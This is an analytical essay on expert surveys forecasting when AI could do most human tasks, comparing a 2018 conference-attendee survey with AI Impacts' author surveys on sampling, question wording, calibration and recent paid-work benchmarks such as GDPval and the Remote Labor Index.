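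Those who doubted that deep learning "in its current form" would be enough can reply that they were right. Besides training today's systems to predict text, developers train them on human judgments of their answers, reward them for solving problems, and connect them to search engines and other software. Whether these additions count as missing ingredients or as ordinary engineering is a matter of taste, which makes the original claim hard to test. A list of the missing ingredients, written at the time, would have settled much of the dispute.

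In interviews held in 2019 and early 2020, 25 experts disagreed strongly about whether deep learning could lead to machines that match average adults on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. Together they named 40 limitations of the approach. Optimists tended to stress scale, while pessimists tended to stress the need for further insights. The interviewer traced the disagreement to five open scientific questions, including how well neural networks can form abstractions. This suggests that the split was not simply between the AGI community and everyone else.

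The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed researchers for its 2025 Presidential Panel report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This looks similar to the opinion in Prague seven years earlier, though the AAAI respondents were a more mainstream group.

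However, "current approaches" meant something quite different in 2025 than in 2018. If the field keeps adopting new methods, a majority can correctly say every few years that today's methods are not enough, even as AI becomes steadily more capable. The AAAI respondents were also judging AGI. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AI to do half of all paid tasks soon, because that milestone doesn't require AGI. Capabilities have advanced a good deal since the AAAI report, so the 76% may no longer describe what researchers think.

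### Thirteen experts and no agreed path

Unlike the 2018 survey, the AGI-09 survey included a direct question about which software paradigm the first AGIs would be based on. According to AI Impacts, the single-method options included neural networks, evolutionary methods, logic that handles uncertainty, and a large store of facts entered by hand. Participants could also choose an integrative design that combined several paradigms. A strong majority thought integrative designs were more likely than narrow technical approaches to contribute critically to human-level AGI.

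The integrative option was a safe choice because respondents could pick it whether they expected mostly neural networks with a little logic or the reverse. Large language models could count as evidence for or against the majority's view, since they are neural networks at their core but developers combine them with search, program execution and databases. Because the option excluded so little, the question measured dislike of single-method approaches more than it identified a path.

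A workshop held the same year tried to produce a roadmap, with a series of milestones along an agreed path from the AI of 2009 to human-level AI. The organisers invited 13 experts, all of whom worked mainly on human-level AI. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the organisers found it difficult to get agreement on much at all, because participants tended to favour roadmaps that fitted their own research.

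What the group produced was a map of seven test scenarios, laid out on a grid. The two axes came from theories of child development by Jean Piaget, who studied how children's reasoning matures, and Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what they learn from other people. The scenarios were:

- learning to play video games in general
- understanding a scene or story
- preschool learning
- reading comprehension
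- school learning
- the Wozniak test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never seen
- the Nilsson test, named after the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in which machines have to do the jobs that people are paid to do

The last of these was the most demanding and is close to the measure that Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee later used. The 2018 survey in effect divided the most extreme part of this classification into percentages.

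Such a map describes what a system should be able to do, but not how to build it. It can also give a misleading picture of progress. Gruetzemacher and Paradice calculated that advances in video games alone had called 43.75% of the map into question by 2019, and that language models brought the total to arguably more than half. The figure for games is so large because the experts had placed video-game learning at every level of development, which covered a wide area of the grid. Gruetzemacher and Paradice warned that it would be as extreme to dismiss these percentages as to treat them as realistic measures of progress towards human-level AI.

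The organisers compared human-level AI to a mountain peak with many routes to the top, where climbers can't tell which route is easiest until they get there. This matters for the dates people give in surveys, because disagreement about the path doesn't by itself mean that the goal is far away. If 13 experts each had a different, independent approach with a 10% chance of success within some period, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%.

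The approaches are probably not independent, though, because several may depend on the same unsolved problem. Suppose all 13 need good long-term memory, which has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and each then has a 20% chance of working. Each approach still has a 10% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹³), or about 47%.

### Drawing the paths as a graph

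Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed that researchers record such dependencies by drawing the paths to human-level AI as a directed graph. Each point would represent a possible future technology or situation, and each arrow would show one leading to another. Long-term memory would be a single point with arrows to many approaches, showing how much depended on it. No one had made such a graph.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice compared the idea with two recent papers that described paths in prose. In one, Tomas Mikolov (who later spoke in Prague) and two co-authors suggested teaching a machine language in a simulated kindergarten, where a scripted teacher sets tasks and gives rewards. In the other, Brenden Lake and colleagues listed what machines would need to learn like people, including an infant's grasp of physical objects and other minds, and the ability to build new concepts from familiar parts.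 Gruetzemacher and Paradice admired both papers but regretted that neither included a diagram of how the pieces fit together.

Developers of language models have followed neither plan closely. They trained the models on huge collections of text instead of in a kindergarten, and did not begin by building in an infant's sense of physics. Mikolov and his co-authors were more accurate in proposing ordinary language as the general way to communicate with intelligent machines. A graph drawn in 2019 from these two papers might well have left out the path the field took, because it could include only paths that someone had thought of.

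Planners in business and government already had several ways of drawing such graphs, though they usually applied them to markets and policies, not to the parts of a technology. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* compares three of them with a new method of Gruetzemacher's own:

| Technique | Number of scenarios | Gives numbers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | 30 to 50 | No | Slow, and needs 15 to 20 experts |
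| Cognitive maps | 8 to 24 | No | Weak at developing scenarios, and not very rigorous |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | 8 to 18 | Yes | Numbers of limited value |
| Judgmental distillation mapping (new) | 6 to 30 | Yes | Expensive, and needs varied experts |

A cognitive map uses arrows to show what people believe causes what, and a fuzzy cognitive map gives those arrows weights. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought scenario network mapping suited the task best, because it treats each scenario both as a whole and as part of something larger. They also suggested an online encyclopaedia in which researchers would describe every known design for human-level AI, so that the links between its pages could help build the graph.

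Their main argument for the new techniques was that the old one had failed in 2009. That is weak support, since one method's failure doesn't show that another will work, and the 2009 workshop seems to have broken down because the experts disagreed, not because of the type of diagram they used. Still, a graph has an advantage over a roadmap here, because thirteen people who can't agree on one route can each add their own, and the result includes their disagreement.

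### Interviews and anonymous rounds

At the time of the 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee interviewed experts using the same questions, which they had earlier refined through interviews with machine-learning specialists. In his 2020 thesis, Gruetzemacher developed two mapping methods of the kind he and Paradice had called for. He reported that leading experts on particular branches of AI had provided significant insights into future progress. However, the thesis mainly contributed methods, and it produced forecasts from only two of the techniques it demonstrated.

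The experts in the thesis's Delphi study answered anonymously. Anonymity might have helped at the 2009 workshop, where each participant had a research programme to defend in front of colleagues. The Delphi experts considered which questions and methods AI forecasters should prioritise, and did not return to the question of paths. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2021) published the result as *Forecasting AI progress: A research agenda*.

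The experts gave high priority to checking forecasts, including ones that have only partly come due, and to the quality of the measures forecasters use. They also wanted forecasts that could guide action. They found statistical methods more promising than judgment alone, but thought adding judgment could help considerably.

The five-year part of the 2018 trend question came due in 2023 and the ten-year part comes due in 2028, so forecasters could learn from it halfway through. The question used training compute, a good measure that others have continued to track. It also shows the limits of extrapolation, since the straight line on OpenAI's chart fitted six years of data, but extending it gave a total that no one could have paid for.

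## Attendee samples compared with samples of published authors

The answers about computing power, like those about dates, came from people the researchers had met at conferences. Surveys of published authors start from a list of names. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had no such list, so they asked people at the three meetings to take part and collected the email addresses of those who agreed. They then emailed each person a link and sent two reminders to those who hadn't finished.

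The researchers write that they selected attendees "at random", but they don't say how. Strictly, a random sample gives everyone present a known chance of selection. An interviewer can approximate this without a list, for example by stopping every twentieth person who comes through a door. An interviewer who picks people out in a corridor will mostly meet those who aren't in a hurry or deep in conversation, and will miss anyone who came for one talk and left.

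The researchers collected 406 addresses (286 in Stockholm and 120 in Prague) and received 203 responses. Of these, 164 were complete (119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague), and 157 were used in the regression. Only seven respondents were women.

The sample of 157 attendees included only seven women, which is low even for this field. Women make up about one in ten of the published authors whom AI Impacts surveys. If the share among attendees was the same, a random sample of 157 would include seven or fewer women only about 1% of the time. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an account of its survey methods, reports that women answered the 2023 author survey at about 66% of the average rate. If women in the attendee survey responded at a similar rate, the expected number would be ten or eleven, and seven would not be unusual. The low count may therefore reflect who answered the email more than whom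 the researchers approached.

### Completion rates that don't match the counts

The preprint gives an overall completion rate of 40.4%, which is correct for 164 complete answers from 406 addresses, but its rates for the two locations don't match its counts. It gives 37.5% for ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, where 119 complete answers from 286 addresses is 41.6%. It gives 50.6% for the HLAI conference in Prague, where 45 from 120 is 37.5%.

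If the researchers collected 317 addresses in Stockholm and 89 in Prague, that would explain both rates, 37.5% and 50.6%, and the addresses would still add up to 406. A misplaced Prague rate would not explain the 50.6%.

| | Stockholm | Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | 119 | 45 |
| Addresses, as printed | 286 | 120 |
| Completion rate from those addresses | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| Completion rate, as printed | 37.5% | 50.6% |
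| Addresses that the printed rates imply | 317 | 89 |

This fits too well to be a coincidence, so the researchers probably had two versions of the split, differing by 31 people, and took the counts from one and the percentages from the other. The preprint doesn't show which version is right.

Whether the printed counts or the printed percentages are correct matters for judging self-selection. If the counts are right, attendees from the two cities finished the survey at similar rates, and chance could easily produce the four-point gap. If the percentages are right, Prague attendees were about a third more likely to finish, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. That would suggest that the survey appealed more to people who had gone to a meeting about human-level AI. If the most interested of them also expected human-level AI soonest, the Prague forecasts would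 be earlier than the typical attendee's.

### Where people select themselves

People could exclude themselves from the survey at several points, starting with the decision to travel. All three conferences were in Europe, so attending was cheaper for Europeans and for people whose employers paid for travel. Attendees also had to think the subject was worth several days of their time, and this selection for interest probably matters most for the HLAI conference.

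The attendee survey's 40.4% completion rate covers only people who agreed to take part and gave the researchers an address. The preprint doesn't report how many refused. If half of those approached agreed, the researchers approached 812 people and got complete answers from 20% of them, about the same as the response rate in the 2016 author survey. The attendee survey's higher rate is therefore not evidence that nonresponse was less of a problem.

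Exactly half of the people who agreed to take the survey never responded. Many had probably said yes out of politeness. Another 39, about 19% of those who responded, started it but didn't finish. The questionnaire asked for a name, employer and job title, and respondents had to answer each question before they could continue. Someone who thought it meaningless to put a percentage on "all human tasks" had a good reason to stop. Such people may well have been sceptics who would have given late dates, though an optimist could have the same objection. Of the 164 complete responses, seven had blanks or dates in an impossible order for at least one scenario, and another fifteen included "never".

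Published authors are a self-selected group too. They chose to work on AI and wrote papers that reviewers at a leading venue accepted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that selection may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. This applies to authors as well as attendees. The sample is narrowed further because the survey team has to find each author's address, and the author has to open the email and finish the survey.

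A survey team working from a list of published authors knows who didn't respond and can look up where those people studied, where they work and how often others cite them. The team can't do this for conference attendees who decline in person, because it has no record of who they were.

### The author surveys and their dates

AI Impacts and its collaborators ran most of the author surveys, and have repeated nearly the same questions since 2016. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey, which defined the milestone somewhat more loosely. The dates below are for a 50% chance of HLMI, or of its equivalent in the 2019 survey.

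| Survey | Whose names were on the list | Answers | Response rate | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML in 2018 | 296 | 20% | 2060 |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in the previous year | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in the previous year | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
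| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2019 response rate overstates the share of authors whose forecasts were used. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors and got 524 responses, but 214 respondents didn't answer the forecasting questions. A technical error had left some questions out of some surveys, and a corrected version five months later only partly fixed the problem. The team also excluded 14 people whose probabilities fell over time or whose answers made no sense. That left 296 people, or 11% of those contacted.

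AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The answers were 21 months old at publication, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think in late 2026.

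Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, surveyed a wider range of people in 2017. His respondents were 200 authors at two general AI conferences, 101 robotics experts who were either authors at a robotics conference or fellows of an engineering society, and 548 readers of an online article about Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives his median 50% dates as 2061 for the AI researchers and 2065 for the roboticists. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee assign the two dates the other way round, but this hardly matters because they are only four years apart. The readers of the article gave 2039.

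### Testing for the people who didn't answer

The 2016 team checked for non-response bias by comparing public information on 406 respondents and 399 randomly chosen authors who hadn't responded. (The 406 is higher than the headline figure of 352 respondents, perhaps because it includes people who started the survey but didn't finish.) The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. The team had also kept the survey to about twelve minutes, offered a payment and left the subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views on AI wouldn't be especially likely to open it.

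In 2019, respondents had somewhat lower h-indexes (a measure of publication output and citations) than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. Zhang and colleagues didn't consider the bias worrying. Among the authors surveyed in 2016, neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected HLMI, so missing some of the most cited researchers probably had little effect on the forecasts. Underrepresenting industry researchers could matter more, since they may know about unpublished work.

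In 2023, AI Impacts told authors only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". It paid participants, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, compared with 73% in 2022 and 81% in the 2018 attendee survey. Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so people especially interested in that question can't have made up much of the sample.

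The clearest sign of bias was that people who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a perfectly representative survey would have found a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts knows how many such people were on its list, so it could correct for this by counting each of their answers about 1.2 times. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee would have needed the conferences' registration records to do the same.

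None of these checks can detect a difference in opinion between people who look alike on paper. Suppose half of all authors expect HLMI within 20 years, and 18% of them respond, compared with 12% of the others. The overall response rate is 15%, as in 2023, but 60% of respondents expect HLMI within 20 years. Citations, gender and country could still match perfectly in both groups. With response rates this low, a modest difference in willingness to respond is enough to move the median by years, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. According to AI Impacts, a recent survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers on broader attitudes to AI had a response rate of only 4%.

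### How precise the medians are

A larger sample does reduce random error. Each randomly drawn person is as likely to give a date before the population's true median as after it, as in a coin toss. In 45 tosses, the number of heads falls between 16 and 29 about 96% of the time, so with the 45 Prague respondents, the true median probably lies between the 16th and 30th earliest answers, or from about the 36th to the 67th percentile of the sample. With 352 people, the range narrows to the 158th to the 195th answer, or about the 45th to the 55th percentile.

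The width of the interval around a median depends on how much people disagree. The regression's margin of error for narrow systems at 90% implies that roughly two thirds of the answers at each conference lay between 0.3 and 3.5 times the median. With that much scatter, Prague's median of 15 years has an interval of about 10 to 26 years. With 352 respondents and the same median, the interval would be about 13 to 18 years.

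The 2016 survey loses some of this advantage because the team gave each author only some of the questions. Its regional breakdown of the HLMI forecasts covers 211 people, which widens the interval to between the 43rd and 57th percentiles. Some narrower milestones had as few as 24 answers. The 2018 attendees all received the five scenarios, so one can compare each person's dates for 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks.

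These intervals also assume random sampling. Nobody knows how far the attendee survey's corridor sample was from random, so its intervals are best read as the minimum uncertainty.

### Too many people from Prague

Prague attendees supplied 45 of the 164 complete answers, or 27%. The HLAI conference in Prague drew a little over 500 people, while the Stockholm meetings drew several thousand. If 5,000 different people attended in Stockholm, Prague's share of all attendees was about 9%. The Prague group gave much earlier dates, so their overrepresentation makes the pooled medians earlier.

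The regression can be used to estimate the size of this effect. The estimate assumes that the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in each city. It also assumes that Prague dates are 51% as far away as Stockholm dates for narrow systems at 90%, and 46% as far away for a single system at 99%. Medians for each city can then be calculated from the pooled medians of 25 and 50 years, and the two groups can be mixed in any proportion.

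| Prague share of the answers | 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 99% of tasks, single system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 62 years |
| 9% | 28 years | 58 years |
| 27% (the actual sample) | 25 years | 50 years |
| 50% | 21 years | 42 years |
| All | 15 years | 28 years |

The calculation gives 15 years for Prague at 90%, which matches the median in the journal version even though that median was not an input to the calculation. This match makes the assumptions look reasonable, at least for that scenario.

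Weighting the two cities by attendance would have moved the median for 90% of tasks from 2043 to about 2046, and the median for 99% from 2068 to about 2076. The first change is small compared with the other uncertainties. The second is larger, but either date implies a very long wait for the last tasks.

Attendance may not give the right weights, though. A reader who wants to know what the AI profession thinks should give Prague even less weight, because 500 people at a specialist meeting are a tiny part of the field, while a reader who thinks AGI researchers are better informed would give them more. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee didn't weight the cities in either way, and their 27% reflects only how many people they met in each city and how many of those finished the survey. The published medians would be easier to use if the researchers had reported them separately for the two cities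 in every scenario.

The regional mix of respondents also affects surveys of authors. In 2016, authors who had studied in Asia gave much earlier dates than those who had studied in North America, and the two groups were almost equal in size. If a conference attracts more papers from China, a survey of its authors could therefore give an earlier date even if nobody changes their mind.

### Whom each kind of sample reaches

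The engineers, executives and founders in the attendee survey may know more than academics about making a system work for a paying customer, which is relevant to a question about paid tasks. In the 2016 author survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry (some did both). Academics may be poor judges of whether a method can do a particular job, such as an insurance clerk's, even if they are good judges of whether it will work in principle.

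Author lists may also miss more of the people closest to the most advanced systems than they did in 2018. Portfolio reports that the team behind the latest survey thinks staff at leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used to build the list. Some of these employees still go to conferences to recruit and to hear about other people's work, so a researcher could meet them there.

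The alternative is to recruit people through personal contacts, which distorts the sample in its own way. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, recently interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports that Palisade found them through its own network and acknowledges having too many people from safety teams. A well-designed attendee survey would be a better way to find out what company researchers expect.

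The main strength of an author list is that another team can reuse it. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and heard from 84, of whom they could match 49 to their earlier answers. Those who replied were less likely to have studied in Asia than those who didn't (14% versus 29%). This may be why the 49 had given a slightly later date in 2016 than the full sample (2062 rather than 2058 under the same analysis). Their move to 2076 can't come from a change in who answered, because the same people answered both times.

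Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had names and email addresses, so they could in principle also have surveyed the same respondents again. Nobody can draw a new sample by the same method, though, because they didn't record it. If a team surveyed ICML attendees today and got earlier forecasts, it wouldn't know whether opinion had changed or whether its interviewers had approached different kinds of people.

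### Frame, wording or year

The surveys differ in their respondents, questions and timing, so a difference between two headline forecasts could come from any or all of these. Some comparisons within surveys vary only one of them at a time.

| What changed | Comparison | 50% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2018 attendees, 90% of tasks, Prague and Stockholm | 15 years and about 30 years |
| People | Walsh's readers and AI researchers, 2017 | 2039 and 2061 |
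| Year | Author surveys, 2022 and 2023 | 2060 and 2047 |
| Question format | 2023 authors who gave dates and those who gave probabilities | 17 years and 34 years |
| Tasks or jobs | 2024 authors | 2042 and 2098 |

The sampling frame affects forecasts a lot when it selects people by their interest in the subject, as the HLAI conference did, or when it includes people outside the field. It matters much less among mainstream researchers. In Walsh's survey, the forecasts of AI researchers and roboticists differed by only four years. When AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, the opinions of authors from the two original conferences were very similar to those of the full sample.

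Surveying people at an event also does not seem to produce early dates by itself. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the philosophy-conference group gave nearly the same median as the two groups drawn from lists, and only the group from the AGI meetings gave a noticeably earlier one.

Wording and format have effects at least as large, with stronger evidence because the author surveys assign the versions at random. The gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs was still 56 years in the latest survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that the gap doesn't come from how the team combined the answers. Among authors who gave dates, the plain median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all jobs.

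The date forecast by published authors moved by only one year from 2016 to 2022. It moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and by five more in the following survey. Changing opinion is therefore a good explanation for differences between the 2016 to 2019 surveys and those from 2023 onwards, but a poor one for differences among the earlier surveys themselves.

Two surveys allow a nearly direct comparison of attendees and authors. About two thirds of respondents to the 2019 author survey had published at ICML 2018 in Stockholm, where Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had approached attendees. Both surveys also used a similar milestone, machines that could collectively do about 90% of paid tasks. Yet the attendees' pooled median forecast was 25 years, while the authors' aggregate forecast was 41.

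Most of this gap probably comes from the question format, since all the attendees gave dates and half of the authors gave probabilities. Zhang and colleagues estimate that authors who gave dates had timelines 57% shorter than the others. If the combined figure of 41 years is the geometric mean of the two formats, authors who gave dates would have said about 27 years (41 × √0.43). The 2016 survey found a smaller effect of about 29%, which would give 35 years. The estimate for Stockholm attendees alone was about 30 years, which falls between these figures, so there may be no real difference between people who attended ICML and people who published there when the format is the same.

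The harder scenarios show the same pattern. In 2016, authors who gave dates predicted that machines would be able to do every task in 40 years. The attendees predicted that machines would be able to do 99% of tasks in 50 years, even though that milestone is easier and their sample included the optimists from Prague. Unlike the authors, the attendees had first made predictions for 50% and 90% of tasks.

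The wording and format of the questions therefore explain more of the difference between the 2018 attendee survey and the author surveys of that period than the sampling frame does. Differences in wording also make some similar dates misleading. The attendees' date for 90% of tasks was 2043, and the most recent author date for HLMI is 2042, but HLMI is the stricter milestone. The authors put it 18 years away, while the attendees put the easier milestone 25 years away.

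## Testing the respondents' forecasts against events

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee included four calibration questions in the 2018 attendee survey to assess how well respondents could forecast, since two groups of forecasters can agree and both be wrong. For each question, respondents estimated the probability of a milestone that could plausibly occur within three years.

### The four calibration questions

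Everyone received two questions about self-driving cars and one about the AI company DeepMind. In Stockholm, the fourth question was whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. In Prague, it was whether deepfakes (fake videos or recordings made with AI) would affect the coming American elections. The preprint only paraphrases these questions, and several outcomes depend on the exact wording.

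| Question | Outcome | What could be disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 cars available by the end of 2019 | A small driverless service near Phoenix, for selected riders | Whether that counts as available |
| Level 5 cars available by the end of 2021 | No | Very little |
| The quality of DeepMind's milestones | Unclear | What DeepMind had to achieve |
| OpenAI beats a professional Dota 2 team (Stockholm) | Lost in August 2018, won in April 2019 | The deadline |
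| Deepfakes affect the 2018 US elections (Prague) | Probably not | What counts as an effect |

A level 4 car drives itself with no person ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. By the end of 2019 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying some passengers near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. It didn't open this service to the general public until October 2020, and nobody could buy such a car. Respondents could therefore claim to have been right whether they had given level 4 a high or a low probability.

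No level 5 car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, existed at the end of 2021. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) still treated robotaxis with that ability as a possible development for 2030.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system lost two matches to professional players in August 2018, at the game's main annual tournament. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, with a restricted choice of characters. The preprint calls the Dota 2 question "very near-term", which suggests that the August tournament was the deadline and that the correct answer was no. The tournament overlapped with the Prague meeting, which is probably why attendees there got a different question.

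No well-known deepfake influenced the American midterm elections that November, but "affect" could mean anything from changing the result of a race to forcing a candidate to deny a fake video.

The DeepMind question is the hardest to settle because the preprint doesn't give a threshold for quality. In late 2020 the company's AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, which would satisfy most standards.

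The preprint reports neither the respondents' answers nor any scores. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee wrote that they could not yet evaluate all the questions, and the deadline for level 5 self-driving cars came a year after the paper appeared in a journal. The journal version's abstract doesn't mention calibration either.

These disputes can change a respondent's score a great deal. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a respondent gave level 4 cars a 70% chance and level 5 cars 0%. If Waymo's service counts as level 4, the respondent's average score for the two questions is 0.045, which is excellent. If it doesn't, the average is 0.245, hardly better than always answering 50%.

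Four questions are too few to measure one person's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who gives each of four independent events a 70% chance will still see two or fewer happen about 35% of the time. Adding respondents doesn't solve this, because they were all forecasting the same four events.

### Naive calibration

As a shortcut, the researchers used a regression variable they called naive calibration, which separated the 41 people who had answered 0% or 100% from the other 116.

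The variable was associated mainly with the width of the range between people's 10% and 90% dates. One group's ranges were about 66% wider than the other's for narrow systems at 99% (coefficient 0.508, p = 0.031) and about 84% wider for a broadly capable system at 99% (coefficient 0.609, p = 0.011).

The preprint doesn't explain which group the variable marks with a 1, so it is unclear which group gave the wider ranges. It seems more likely to be the people who avoided claiming certainty, since it would be odd if the 41 who claimed certainty about near events were unusually uncertain about distant ones.

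Treating absolute certainty as an error is right in principle, but someone who thought level 5 cars had a 1 in 500 chance of arriving by the end of 2021 would probably have typed 0, and that answer would have scored well under a scoring rule. One question also differed between the cities. If the Dota 2 question received more answers of 0% or 100% than the deepfake question, the method would mark more people in Stockholm as in error even if both groups were equally good at forecasting.

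Six of the ten reported R² values fell when the researchers added the calibration variable, which also looks wrong at first. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that a regression accounts for. Adding a variable can't lower it if the respondents stay the same, because giving the new variable a coefficient of zero would reproduce the old fit.

The R² values in the preprint are probably adjusted R², which includes a penalty for each extra variable and falls when the new variable's p-value is above roughly 0.32. All six falls in the preprint occur where the p-value is 0.415 or higher, and all four rises where it is 0.265 or lower.

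The penalty doesn't explain why the other coefficients moved. For the 50% date of narrow systems at 90%, the calibration variable's coefficient is −0.001, so adding the variable should have left the other coefficients almost unchanged, but the one for Prague went from −0.676 to −0.645. The two regressions probably covered slightly different people, perhaps because some respondents left a calibration question blank.

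The researchers highlighted the broadly capable system at 99%, where R² rose by 1.85 percentage points for the date and 5.82 for the range. But the starting values for this scenario are identical to those for narrow systems at 99%, so the researchers may have measured both rises from the wrong baseline. A p-value of 0.265 in a sample of this size implies that adjusted R² for the date should have risen by only about 0.2 points. The discussion also wrongly describes the p-values for Prague as slightly reduced, when all ten rose. The researchers called the test inconclusive, and these problems weaken it further.

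### The forecasts for 2023 and 2028

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 40% of human tasks by mid-2023 and 60% by mid-2028. The first date has passed, but nobody can show conclusively whether that forecast was right. No one has a list of all the tasks people were paid to do in 2018, and the survey didn't specify how to weight them or how reliably AI had to do each one.

Economists have run into a similar problem in estimating how much AI will raise productivity. Karger and colleagues describe several estimates that start from which tasks AI can do. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from the tasks that GPT-4, the leading model of mid-2023, could do with the help of other software, and estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Daron Acemoglu estimated about 0.07 points, because he judged most of the exposed tasks to be of low value, not yet reliably automatable,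 or both. The estimates differ partly because the economists disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how much of the work it can usefully do.

The 40% forecast for 2023 was probably too high, unless a rough draft counts as a completed task. If 40% of all tasks are physical and machines could do 5% of those in 2023, AI would have had to do about 63% of the other tasks to reach 40% overall. The chatbots of mid-2023 probably could not do that many at the level of a typical worker, since they made frequent factual errors and could barely operate other software.

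If 40% of tasks are physical and machines can do 10% of those in 2028, AI would have to do 93% of non-physical tasks to reach 60% of all tasks. If only 20% of tasks are physical, it would have to do 73%. So people who agree about what AI can do might still disagree about whether the 2028 forecast came true.

Respondents also gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of human tasks by 2028. In the preprint, 2028 is the median date for narrow systems, while the median for a broadly capable system is 15 years, or 2033. If 40% of tasks are physical, AI that could do all the other tasks would still need machines to do three quarters of the physical ones to reach 90%.

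The journal version's highlights restate the same forecast as a 1-in-10 chance of AI systems that "outperform humans at 90% of human tasks this decade". Gruetzemacher and colleagues had asked about tasks done at or above the level of a typical human, so matching that level would have been enough. Because the article came out in December 2020, a reader could easily take "this decade" to run to the end of 2029 or 2030, but ten years from the survey is mid-2028. Someone who tested the forecast using the highlight instead of the survey question would apply a harder standard and a later deadline.

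### Tests of AI on paid work

Researchers now test AI directly on work that people are paid to do, which nobody was doing on this scale in 2018. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim.

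*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had already paid for, and reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Typical projects include animating an advertisement, arranging a song for a list of instruments, and drawing floor plans.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

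| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Main kind of work | Research and writing | Finance, consulting and law | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| How graders decide | Experts compare the result with a professional's | An AI model checks a list of facts | Experts compare the result with a professional's |
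| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Scores have risen since then. On GDPval, graders judged GPT-5.5's work as good as or better than a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. OpenAI developed both the model and the test, and reported the result itself. It has since released stronger models.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, almost twice the score of the next best model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the score as 16.1%. Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in July 2026.

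Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better testing conditions. The first AI agents had one hour per project and, as Brand and Burnham note, little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows 24 hours, provides more than 30 professional applications, and has a second AI agent criticise the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The budget per project also rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more to run. The newer scores are closer to what AI can do, but the sixfold rise overstates how much the models improved.

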